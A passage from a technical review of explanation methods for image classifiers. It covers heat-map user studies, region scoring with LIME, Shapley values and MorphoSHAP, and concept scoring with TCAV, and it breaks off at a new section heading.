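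This tests whether people can tell which word a map belongs to, not whether they can predict the model, and a map that helps with one may not help with the other. If a dog's fur raises the model's score for "cat", a cat map that highlights the dog is correct. Bilgiç and colleagues call such a map a hallucination because there is no cat in the picture. That makes sense for someone who wants to locate cats, but a developer who wants to know why the model confuses the two animals would lose useful information. When the researchers checked faithfulness using the original embeddings, OSP improved the results of three methods and left a fourth almost unchanged, so it does not seem to make maps of objects that are present less faithful.

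### Other tests of understanding

Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues ran an earlier test in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), which introduced TCAV, a method for scoring concepts. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. They tested the networks on pictures without captions, which showed whether each network relied more on the caption or on the rest of the picture. They then showed heat maps to 50 people, who rated how important the caption and the rest of the picture were to the network.

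People identified the more important of the two options 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment used two heat-map methods, and whenever one conveyed the right answer, the other did not. A user with only one map could not have known whether it was the right one.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* found a small benefit in a user study of maps made by LRP, a method that passes the class score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs. People saw example pictures with or without these maps and predicted whether the network would recognise the object in a new picture. They were right about 61% of the time with maps and about 55% without. The maps helped them notice particular features that the network was sensitive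 to, but this did little to help them predict the result for a new picture.

One reason may be that people's ideas about the network included things that a heat map can't mark. Alqaraawi's (2022) thesis, *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications*, draws on four user studies and sorts people's comments into categories that include image quality and the view of the object, neither of which has a location in the picture. The sepia tone of Ribeiro and colleagues' photographs posed the same difficulty. Alqaraawi concludes that heat maps improve people's predictions "only moderately".

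*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three heat map methods on people with more technical knowledge. It analysed answers from 166 graduates in information or communication technology. For each of twelve ImageNet classes, participants saw three pictures with their heat maps. They estimated what percentage of pictures of that class the network labels correctly, then predicted which of six more pictures it would get right.

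Grad-CAM gave the best results, but the differences were small. People who saw its maps misjudged the network's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. They also misjudged 37% of the individual pictures, compared with 40% for the LIME group. Grad-CAM's difference from guided backpropagation on individual pictures was not significant. Because no group worked without heat maps, the study doesn't show whether any of the maps helped.

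Kares and colleagues had predicted that guided backpropagation would do best, because they thought people prefer edges to surfaces. It did score best on four of the seven mathematical measures, including the deletion test. This is a reason to be wary of the measures, since guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random values.

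The entropy figures are relevant to the complaint about too many features. The Grad-CAM maps had an average entropy of 10.49, which corresponds to about 36,000 equally important pixels, while the guided backpropagation maps averaged 9.30, or about 11,000 pixels. People did better with Grad-CAM, even though it spread its scores over about three times as many pixels. This fits the idea that people read a smooth map as a few patches.

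Comparisons within each method gave mixed results. People who saw guided backpropagation maps judged the network more accurately when the maps had low entropy, as the complaint predicts, but people who saw Grad-CAM maps did so when entropy was high. Kares and colleagues also found that higher "sparseness" went with better judgements for guided backpropagation and LIME, which they interpret as evidence that complex maps helped. They seem to have read the scale backwards. Quantus, the software they used, calculates sparseness as a Gini index, on which a higher value means a more concentrated map. On that reading, more concentrated maps helped, which agrees with the entropy result for guided backpropagation. All these comparisons rest on only twelve classes, so a few unusual classes could have produced any of the results.

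### Can a map reveal a wrong prediction?

People who use a classifier at work often need to decide whether to believe a label they can already see, rather than predict what the label will be. *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, addresses this problem. Its studies tested four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, people saw four possible labels for a picture, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct label.

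Explanations made people more inclined to trust predictions, even incorrect ones, and did not differ enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones. We would expect this from Rudin's example, because if the map for "flute" looks like the map for "husky", people can't tell from it that "flute" is wrong. However, Kares and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that people did better than chance with Grad-CAM, so its maps gave them some information.

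Researchers have criticized the design of these studies. Colin and colleagues object that one study with the same four-choice task simplified some of the explanations for participants. They consider complexity an important property of an explanation and think removing it makes the comparison unfair. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that *HIVE* asked people for finer ratings of vague qualities than they can reliably give, and that it wrongly assumed every part of an explanation is interpretable by itself. The second point applies mainly to methods that explain a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples, but it resembles Li's complaint about single pixels.

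Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to accept or reject a network's labels. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, heat maps were no more effective than a much simpler aid, showing people the most similar pictures from the network's training data. On dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart, people who used heat maps made worse decisions than the network would have made alone. Example pictures also came close to concept lists in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

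With both the dog breeds and the foxes, the important parts of the two classes are in the same places and look much alike, so when a map marks the muzzle, the person still has to work out what is distinctive about it. A lay person often can't, and may then take a well-placed patch as a sign that the network is reliable. The experiment doesn't show that this is why people did worse, but it would explain why heat maps could be harmful and not just useless.

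### Ratings of trust and preference

Researchers often ask people directly whether an explanation is clear or makes them trust the model. This is easy, but the answers can be misleading. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, for example, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared gradient maps from three versions of a network: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training plus a step that smooths the network's internal activations. They asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate maps of clothing pictures and CIFAR-10 photographs from 1 to 5.

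| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The explanation provides sufficient information" | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| "I trust the model's classification" | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Share who found this map the most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students clearly preferred the cleaner maps, but they gave the lowest trust ratings to the most accurate network, which made about half as many mistakes on CIFAR-10 as the other two. Their ratings are partly defensible, because the other two networks were adversarially trained to resist deliberate attacks. Those two classified about 54% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary network. However, the students did not know which network had produced which map, and the study did not test whether they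 could infer anything about accuracy or resistance to attack from the maps.

Their comments suggest that they judged the maps partly by how well they fitted the object. They praised smoothed maps for matching the object better and complained that ordinary ones highlighted irrelevant pixels. This standard is reasonable only when the network relies on the object. If it relies on the background, a correct map looks wrong to a person who expects the object to be highlighted. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, also found biases in how people rate heat maps.

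Ratings can also fail to detect real differences between methods. In the study by Kares and colleagues, the three groups were about equally satisfied with their maps and trusted the maps and the network equally, but the Grad-CAM group had a better idea of how accurate the network was.

Higher trust is not always the right goal. The explanations in the original husky experiment were useful because they made people trust the classifier less. Whether people should trust a model more depends on how reliable it is. A rise in trust is therefore informative only if people trust reliable models more than unreliable ones, and none of these ratings show that they did.

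### Where heat maps do help

The broadest overview is Müller's (2024) *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a systematic review of 68 user studies. Heat maps improved people's performance in some studies, but often had no effect or made it worse. Benefits were less common in image-focused tasks, where people interpret the picture, than in AI-focused tasks, where they judge the model. In AI-focused tasks, heat maps helped mostly with pictures the model got wrong, and in image-focused tasks, with pictures it got right. The choice of heat-map method had surprisingly little influence.

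This pattern makes sense if a heat map mainly directs attention. A bright patch can lead a person to the part of the picture they need to see, such as a small defect in a weld, when the model is right, but it leads them away from that part when the model is wrong. Someone checking the model itself can learn the most from these mistakes, because a patch in an unexpected place suggests what went wrong.

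Heat maps are therefore most promising when the question is about a place, such as whether the network uses the animal or the snow in the husky experiment, which is the clearest success. They are less suited to asking which feature of the ear separates the two foxes. Even when the question is about a place, heat maps can fail. People in the TCAV paper's experiment also had to choose between two places, the caption and the rest of the picture, and did no better than chance.

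The difference may come from the maps. Gradient-based maps often highlight sharp edges, and printed letters have many of them, so a caption can look important even if the network ignores it. The snow experiment worked best with Grad-CAM and occlusion, which mark larger areas. The way people learned also differed. Colin and colleagues gave their participants 15 pictures with the network's labels, many of them wrong, so people could check whether the label changed with the background. In the caption experiment, people based each rating on four pictures of one class, so they had little chance to check their reading of the map.

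A developer can go further than either group by changing the picture. If the heat map suggests that the network relies on snow, they can paste the same husky onto grass and run the network again. If the label changes from "wolf" to "husky" on most of the pictures they try, the network depends on the background, whether or not the original map was accurate. The heat map only has to suggest what to test. This can save a lot of time when the developer would not have thought of the snow. But if the network relies on something that the map doesn't mark, or that the developer can't recognise in the marked area, they may never think of the right test.

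## Does it help to score regions instead of pixels?

Scoring regions instead of pixels cuts an explanation from tens of thousands of numbers to a few dozen, which makes it practical to test many combinations of regions. However, the result depends on how the regions are drawn. There is also little evidence so far that people predict a model better from region scores than from a smooth heat map. In a comparison by Kares and colleagues, people who saw LIME's regions did slightly worse than those who saw Grad-CAM maps.

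### How LIME scores regions

Ribeiro and colleagues separate the features a model uses from the features its explanation uses. The network still receives pixels, but LIME describes the picture as a row of switches, one for each region, which can be on or off. The regions are superpixels, and any standard algorithm can draw them. LIME then works as follows:

1. It makes altered copies of the picture. For each copy, it randomly decides how many regions to keep and which ones, and greys out the rest.
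2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the class.
3. It gives each copy $z$ a weight $\pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$, where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original picture $x$. Copies that resemble the original count for more, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. It chooses at most $K$ regions with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so pushes many of them to exactly zero.
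5. It fits the weights of the chosen regions again without the penalty.

The last step looks for the weighted sum $g$ of the switches $z'$ that best matches the classifier's outputs $f(z)$, which means minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2.$$

The weights in $g$ are the importance scores. In an example with photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues set $K$ to 10, explained the three most probable classes separately, and showed only the regions with positive weights. Explaining each prediction by Inception, an image network of the time, took around ten minutes.

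The scores depend on $\sigma$. Suppose a picture has two regions, and $g$ includes a constant term, as it does in the usual software. If $\sigma$ is very large, all four possible copies have nearly equal weight, and each region scores ½ whether the model computes the AND or the OR of the regions. If $\sigma$ is very small, the copy with both regions grey has almost no weight. LIME then measures what happens when one region disappears, so both scores approach 1 for AND and 0 for OR. Two people can therefore get different scores for the same prediction if they use different values of $\sigma$, without either having made a mistake.

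Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is far from linear even near the picture. They suggest showing the user how well the sum fits the altered copies. If the four copies are weighted equally, the sum is off by ¼ on each of them, for both AND and OR. The user would learn that the scores are approximate, but not how the regions work together.

### Trying every combination

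With two regions, there are only four outputs, so a developer can show them all instead of summarising the model's behaviour in two scores.

| Visible regions | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value of each region is ½ in both models, but the four outputs distinguish the models. For the husky and wolf classifier, the two regions could be the animal and the background. The four outputs would show whether snow alone is enough for the label "wolf" or whether the network also needs an animal.

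This soon becomes impractical, because $m$ regions have $2^m$ combinations. Three regions give eight outputs, which a person can read. Ten give 1,024, which is few enough to calculate exact Shapley values quickly but far too many to show. Fifty superpixels, a typical number, give about $10^{15}$, so an exact calculation would take more than 35,000 years at a thousand runs per second.

Programs therefore try a sample of the combinations. Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a weighted sum, but it weights the altered copies so that the fitted scores estimate Shapley values. A small sample can be enough when there are few units. Prabhakaran and colleagues, who score shapes, varied the number of combinations from 32 to 4,096. They measured the effect with the deletion test and with the insertion test, which restores units to an empty picture in order of importance and records how quickly the class score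 rises. The insertion score rose only from 0.871 to 0.875, and the deletion score, where lower is better, fell from 0.264 to 0.244. Neither score improved beyond 256 combinations.

Arranging the regions in a tree, in which each large region divides into smaller ones, also saves runs. Owen values, a relative of Shapley values, average only over orders in which all parts of a branch are added together. Four regions can be added in 24 orders, but only eight of these keep two given pairs together. The saving grows rapidly with the number of regions, and a program can save more runs by leaving unimportant branches undivided.

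The tree also changes the scores, even when the model and the picture stay the same. If the model computes the OR of three regions, the first region added gets all the credit, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓. If the tree puts the first two regions in one branch, the third is added first in half of the allowed orders, so its Owen value is ½ and the other two get ¼ each.

### What groups can represent that single features can't

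You, Qu and colleagues make the theoretical case for groups in the 2025 version of *Sum-of-Parts*. They study models whose output is a sum of contributions $\alpha_i$, each computed from one group of features $G_i$. In a per-feature model, every group has a single member. To test such a sum, they insert a subset $S$ of the features into an empty input and compare the predicted change with the real one:

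$$\text{error}(S) = \Big|\, f^*(x_S) - f^*(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i \Big|.$$

Here $f^*$ is the function that the sum should represent, and $x_S$ is the input in which all features outside $S$ are zero. A group contributes only when all its members are present.

Their theorem concerns functions of on/off features that add two products, where a third of the features appear in both. The smallest example is

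$$f^*(x) = x_1x_2 + x_2x_3.$$

Let the three features be a dog's ears, muzzle and collar, in that order. The output rises by 1 when the ears and muzzle are both present, and by another 1 when the muzzle and collar are both present. No feature adds anything alone. The best per-feature scores are 0 for the ears, 1 for the muzzle and 0 for the collar. They predict 1 instead of 0 for the muzzle alone, and 1 instead of 2 for all three features. That is a total error of 2 over all eight subsets, and no other per-feature scores give a lower total. If we instead give a score of 1 to each of two groups, "ears and muzzle" and "muzzle and collar", every prediction is correct.

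For longer products, You and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the total error and find that it grows exponentially with the number of features. The average error can still be tiny, because the total covers all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features, and that number doubles with every feature. With 30 features, giving each a score of zero produces a total error of 2,048, or an average of 0.000002 across about 1.07 billion subsets. A list of zeros is a useless explanation, but its average error is low because almost every subset lacks part of both products, so the real output is 0.

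Complete scores do much worse. They must add up to 2, the output with all features present, so the scores in a randomly chosen subset add up to 1 on average, but the real output is nearly always 0. By the theorem, per-feature scores can't represent these functions exactly, but the growing total doesn't measure how badly a typical explanation misleads people.

A second theorem shows that groups can represent any sum of $m$ products exactly, using at most $m$ groups, but $m$ can be large. The AND of ten regions is a single product, so it needs only one group. The OR of two regions is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, which needs three groups with scores of 1, 1 and −1. The OR of ten regions needs 1,023 groups, one for every combination. Groups therefore make an explanation shorter when features work only in combination, and much longer when they can replace one another.

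The theorem doesn't provide the groups for a real photograph, so *Sum-of-Parts* trains a network to find them. An added module scores the picture's patches up to 20 times and puts the top 20% into a group each time. The original, unchanged classifier then labels the picture once for each group, with all other patches hidden. A final module gives each group a weight, and many weights are exactly zero. The output is the weighted sum of the predictions. Training requires only the usual picture labels, not hand-marked groups.

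On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, the new model mislabelled 26.7% of the pictures, compared with 9.7% for the original classifier. The new model was still the most accurate of the compared models that predict by adding up contributions from parts of a picture. Using five groups of patches worked about as well as using twenty, but using only two raised the error rate by six percentage points. A list of five groups is short enough to read, although each group covers a fifth of the picture and its patches need not be connected.

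You et al. also checked whether the positions of the groups revealed the label, a possibility that complicated the results of Carter et al. They trained a separate network to guess the class from the outlines of the groups alone. It was right 0.10% of the time, which is chance for 1,000 classes. With groups made from one older scoring method, it was right 13.40% of the time.

The weights faithfully describe how the new model combines its groups, because the model computes its output from them. They don't explain the original classifier, which is more accurate. They also don't explain why the classifier predicts "beagle" from one particular fifth of the picture, since that step still uses the whole network.

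### Who draws the regions?

Most methods that explain an existing classifier divide the image into regions before running the classifier. Superpixel algorithms group pixels by position and colour, so a black and white dog may be split into several pieces, and its white leg may be grouped with the surrounding snow. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Explain Any Concept* that the right size is hard to choose, because larger superpixels are easier to read but less accurate.

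The number of regions alone can change the explanation. Suppose a classifier outputs "wolf" if it sees an animal or any piece of snow. If the snow is one region, the snow and the animal each have a Shapley value of ½. If the algorithm cuts the snow into nine regions, each of the ten regions has a value of 0.1. The snow's total share rises from 50% to 90%, although the classifier is the same. A user who adds up the highlighted regions will get a different impression from one who sees the snow as a single region.

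Sun and colleagues take their regions from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained to outline the objects in a picture. They call the regions concepts, but each is a place in one picture rather than a property like "striped". Estimating Shapley values requires many runs of the classifier, which is slow if the classifier is large, so they train a small stand-in for each picture. It takes the list of visible regions, approximates the classifier's internal features, and passes them to the classifier's own final layer. They then estimate the Shapley values from 50,000 sampled combinations of regions and show the highest-scoring regions with the rest hidden. The stand-in is easier to train because it only has to work for one picture, but its errors affect the scores.

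Regions that follow objects are easier to recognise, which helps if the classifier relies on whole objects but is misleading if it relies on something else, such as the edge where fur meets snow. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) warns that the method could use unrelated regions to explain predictions about medical images. A tool trained on everyday objects won't necessarily outline the tissue that matters to a diagnosis.

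Newer tools give the user more control. *SAM 3* (2025), from Meta, outlines everything in a picture that matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". A developer could ask for "snow", get all of it as one region, and avoid the problem of the nine pieces. But the outlines would then reflect the developer's guess about what matters, and there would be no scores for things the developer didn't ask for.

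*ShapBPT* (2026) uses regions of different sizes. It builds a tree by merging neighbouring areas step by step into larger ones, so that the branches follow the contours of the picture, and estimates Owen values for the branches. It can divide important areas finely and leave the rest coarse.

MorphoSHAP, the method of Prabhakaran and colleagues, uses brightness to find shapes in a picture. For each grey level, it collects the connected areas darker or brighter than that level and fills any holes in them. The resulting shapes are either separate or nested. It discards shapes that overlap too much with those it has already kept, and estimates Shapley values for the rest. It then assigns each shape one of eight size classes, from under 1% to over half of the picture, and one of six names: elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex.

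Prabhakaran and colleagues compared several of these units on ImageNet, averaging over three networks:

| Units that receive scores | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with Integrated Gradients | 0.144 | 0.435 |
| Up to 50 superpixels, with KernelSHAP | 0.223 | 0.736 |
| Tree of rectangles | 0.280 | 0.847 |
| Tree that follows the picture (ShapBPT) | 0.175 | 0.792 |
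| Shapes (MorphoSHAP) | 0.126 | 0.876 |

Regions that follow the picture's contours did not clearly beat a tree of plain rectangles. They improved the deletion score on four of five image collections but worsened the insertion score on four of five. These results therefore give no evidence that regions with natural-looking borders are generally better at capturing what a classifier uses.

MorphoSHAP has the best scores in the table, but the comparison favours it. The tests restored or removed each of its shapes all at once, and a single shape can cover half the picture. Restoring that much in one step often brings back the prediction, whereas a method that restores a few pixels at a time needs many steps. A fairer test would compare all methods after each had restored the same area.

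The settings also matter. On a smaller set of pictures, MorphoSHAP's insertion score fell from 0.875 to 0.737 with four size classes instead of eight. Filling missing shapes with black instead of grey lowered the score from 0.875 to 0.786, so scoring larger units does not remove the need to choose a baseline.

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested the accuracy of the names on German traffic signs, whose shapes are fixed by law. The better of their two naming programs found and correctly named 74% of the signs' shapes, including 87% of the triangles but only 68% of the circles. Mistakes are likely to be more common in explanations of ordinary photographs, since few objects have such simple outlines.

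The names also let the program count how often a shape, such as a rectangle, was the most important one for a class across many pictures. However, the published counts need checking, because the share for rectangles in street signs is 46.2% in the text but 10.0% in the table it refers to.

### Pictures with billions of pixels

Microscope slides are so large that the choice of regions can't be avoided. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, explain a classifier that looks for tumours in slides of 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels. The classifier divides each slide into patches of 224 × 224 pixels, the size of a whole image in most of the earlier experiments. The largest slide contains about 110,000 patches, so covering them one at a time would take that many runs. Covering a few huge squares instead could locate a small tumour only roughly.

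Their method, WaFR, starts with large squares and divides only those that seem to matter:

1. It splits the slide into 16 squares, blurs each in turn, and records how much the tumour score drops.
2. It keeps every square whose drop is more than a quarter of the largest one, and splits it into four.
3. It repeats this with the smaller squares until they are the size of one patch.
4. It then blurs random combinations of larger blocks 127 times and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, to rank the areas that the search did not divide.

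If the search divides at most $k$ squares at each of $\ell$ levels, it needs at most $17 + 4k\ell$ runs. Doubling the width of a picture quadruples the number of pixels but adds only one level. In artificial pictures with one target, each doubling added 4.7 runs on average. At a width of 8,192 pixels, the search took around 200 runs to find the target to within 8 pixels, whereas covering every 8 × 8 square separately would take more than a million.

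On the slides, WaFR needed a median of 176 runs. Danese and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the ranking of patches with outlines of the tumours. Given one patch inside a tumour and one just outside it, WaFR ranked the tumour patch higher about 95% of the time. An older method, h-Shap, did so 92% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, h-Shap splits squares into four and calculates exact Shapley values, which takes $2^4 = 16$ runs per split. On the one slide they timed, h-Shap used 27,968 runs and WaFR used 458. ShapBPT would have needed an estimated 1.8 terabytes of memory.

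The search saves runs by assuming that a large square can be ignored if blurring it changes little. This fails when evidence is redundant. Imagine a slide with two tumours in different squares, either of which is enough for a high score. Blurring one leaves the other in place, so the score may barely drop whichever square is blurred, and the search may not divide either one. This is the OR model again, and it is realistic for tumours, because one is enough to make a slide positive. Danese and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In their tests on pictures with up to 16 targets, the search found at least 95% of them, but the classifier added the targets up, so blurring any target always changed the score.

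A good match with the tumour outlines also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since a classifier may use tissue outside the tumour. Developers who can access the network's internal values may not need the search, because Grad-CAM, which uses those values, located the tumours better than WaFR and did better on the deletion test.

### Do people understand shapes better?

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested MorphoSHAP on 43 people, who completed 976 trials with ImageNet photographs. (An appendix lists 42 people and 20 images per person, which would make 860 trials at most, even with 43 people.) In each trial, people first saw one method's heat map next to the picture with everything hidden except the region that method ranked highest, and identified the object by choosing one of four classes or "not sure". They then saw the whole picture, its correct label and the maps from all four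 methods, and picked the one or two maps that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation.

| Method | Objects named correctly | Maps preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP (tree of rectangles) | 81.6% | not reported |

People strongly preferred MorphoSHAP's maps, but they named slightly more objects correctly with Grad-CAM, which had the highest accuracy of the four methods. The gap was two percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 244 trials per method. The statistical test shows only that accuracy differed somewhere among the four methods, so it doesn't support Prabhakaran and colleagues' conclusion that MorphoSHAP significantly improved accuracy compared with the alternatives. The researchers also describe MorphoSHAP as the fastest to use, with a median of 6.78 seconds per picture,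 but the differences in time were not significant.

All methods revealed the same amount of each picture, so none could do better just by showing more. But that amount was always the size of MorphoSHAP's most important shape. For the other methods, the program revealed the highest-scoring pixels until they covered the same area. MorphoSHAP therefore always showed one complete shape, while the others might have done better with a larger or smaller area.

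The researchers call the naming task forward simulation, but participants answered the question "What is this object?" rather than predicting the classifier's answer. Maps that show recognisable objects therefore do well on the task, whether or not the classifier used those objects. If the classifier relied on the grass around a dog, a faithful map would reveal grass and people would fail to name the dog, while a map that revealed the dog's face would make it easy to name.

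The preferences have the same weakness. People saw the correct label before choosing, and the instructions asked for maps that highlighted the relevant pixels without being too broad. Someone who doesn't know what the classifier used can only judge relevance by looking at the object. The result suggests that people find shapes tidier than the alternatives. Researchers could test whether shapes also help people understand a classifier by repeating Colin and colleagues' experiment with MorphoSHAP's maps.

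### Evidence that no region can isolate

Like the heat maps of the foxes, region scores don't show which feature of an ear matters, because hiding the ear removes its colour, outline and texture together. Smaller regions don't solve this, because half an ear still has a colour and a texture. MorphoSHAP's names add some information about outlines, but Prabhakaran and colleagues expect the method to work less well when a prediction depends on fine texture. A developer can separate the features by changing one and leaving the region in place, for example by recolouring the ear without altering its outline.

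Other evidence covers the whole picture and has no border. Suppose the "retro" model that Ribeiro and colleagues describe outputs the fraction of a picture that has a sepia tint, and LIME divides a fully sepia picture into 20 equal regions. Greying out any region lowers the output by 0.05, so all 20 get the same score. These scores are accurate, but the user sees an evenly coloured map, which would look the same if the model responded to blur, film grain or low contrast.

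The wrong fill can completely hide a model's reliance on the tint. WaFR replaces a region with blocks of its own average colour, which removes detail but keeps the tint. A "retro" model would give nearly the same output whichever region WaFR blurred, so every region would score about zero. A grey fill would make every region look equally important, although the model relies on the same tint in both cases.

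LIME and Shapley values can score any feature that a program can switch on and off, including features that are not regions of a picture. A program can remove a sepia tint from a whole picture as easily as it can grey out a patch. With one switch for the tint and another for the people in the photograph, four runs would show whether the label "retro" depends on the tint, the people or both. However, an algorithm that divides a picture into regions will not produce the switch for the tint.

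## Does it help to name concepts instead of marking places?

In the most direct comparison with heat maps, concepts helped people predict a classifier's decisions on two of three tasks, and they helped most when people also saw where each concept was. A concept is a property that a person can recognise, such as "striped", linked to a pattern in the network's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute. A concept doesn't need a border, so an explanation can refer to a texture or tint that marking a region can't isolate. But a person or program has to decide which concepts to look for, and the network may rely on something else.

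### How TCAV scores a concept

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, checks whether a class score rises when a picture's activations become slightly more like those of a concept. The user defines the concept with example pictures. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, illustrate the method with stripes and zebras:

1. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.
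2. The network processes both sets, and a program records the activations at one chosen layer.
3. The program trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The boundary between them is a flat surface. The vector $v$ at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra photograph $x$, the program calculates how fast the zebra score changes as the activations $a(x)$ move along $v$. This is the directional derivative $S(x)$.
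5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive.

In symbols, if $h$ is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the zebra score and $X$ is the set of zebra photographs,

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}.$$

TCAV takes the same kind of derivative as a gradient map, but in a direction that means something to the user. It also gives one number for the whole class, so the result doesn't depend on where a concept such as stripes appears in each photograph.

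Li gives the example of a TCAV score of 0.8, which means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 80% of the zebra photographs. The TCAV score does not measure the size of the effect, because the calculation keeps only the sign of $S(x)$. If $S(x)$ is 0.01 in eight photographs and −3 in two others, the TCAV score is still 0.8, but the average of $S(x)$ is about −0.59, so on average a small step towards "striped" lowers the zebra score. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that includes the size.

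Like a plain gradient, the derivative $S(x)$ measures only the effect of a tiny step. If a photograph contains so many stripes that the zebra score has levelled off, $S(x)$ is zero and the photograph doesn't count towards the TCAV score.

### Why a single run is not enough

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random, and the resulting TCAV score can be high. At the last layer of many networks, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every photograph. $S(x)$ then has the same sign for all of them, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, except in the rare case where $S(x)$ is exactly zero. A meaningless vector would score 1 about half the time.

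Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but the test correctly rejected it. Li describes a variant that uses at least ten runs and compares the concept's scores with those of random concepts.

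Passing the test means that the score is consistent, not necessarily large. If scores vary by about 0.1 between runs, 500 runs are enough to distinguish an average of 0.52 from 0.5.

TCAV has found some plausible faults. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and the network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. A doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight. A heat map could have marked the aneurysms in one picture, but she would have had to look through many maps to find the pattern.

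They also ran TCAV on the networks from their caption experiment, in which people with heat maps did no better than chance at telling whether a network relied on the caption or the rest of the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched the right answers. But the researchers interpreted these scores themselves and gave the 50 participants only the heat maps, so the experiment doesn't show that other people would understand a network better with TCAV. TCAV also had the advantage of testing only the two concepts that mattered.

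### The concept depends on its example pictures

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether two collections of example pictures give the same concept vector. For one scene-recognition network, they calculated vectors for 32 concepts, first with pictures from the ADE20k dataset and then with pictures from Pascal. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was 0.078, an angle of about 85 degrees, which is close to the 90 degrees between unrelated directions.

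The vectors were reasonably good at recognising their concepts, on average ranking a picture with the concept above one without it more than 85% of the time. In a layer with hundreds of activations, many directions separate pictures with dogs from those without, and the one the linear classifier finds depends on what else is in the pictures. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, so the two collections probably show them in different surroundings.

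The same problem affected two other methods. A simple weighted list of concepts explained the label "hockey arena" with grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the researchers used ADE20k, but with plaything and road when they used Pascal. NetDissect, which labels individual neurons, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels between the two datasets. It labeled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using example pictures that resemble the network's training data.

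TCAV's significance test does not catch this, because it changes the random pictures but keeps the concept pictures the same. If every picture of "striped" shows an animal, each run can produce a vector that partly means "animal". *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) identifies two further sources of variation: the choice of random pictures and chance in training the linear classifier. Repeated runs help with both.

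Sorting other pictures by how well they match a concept's vector is a useful check on what the vector represents. Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, so the vector may represent suits as much as the people wearing them. Anyone who saw only the word "CEO" next to a score would miss this.

Similar concepts can also share a score. In Li's example, both "striped" and "zigzagged" passed the test for zebras. The network might respond to zigzags, or the two vectors might just point in similar directions. For such cases, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the random pictures with pictures of the competing concepts. A vector trained on stripes against dots and meshes leaves out much of what the three patterns have in common.

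Another objection, from Ramaswamy and colleagues, is that many concepts are harder to recognise than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. If a network can't reliably recognise a bathtub, it is unlikely to recognise bathrooms mainly by their bathtubs. This is a good reason to doubt such explanations, but it doesn't disprove them, because a network can combine several unreliable signs into a reliable answer. The researchers also measured how learnable the concepts were using a different network from the one that recognised the scenes.

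### ACE finds concepts by grouping pieces of pictures

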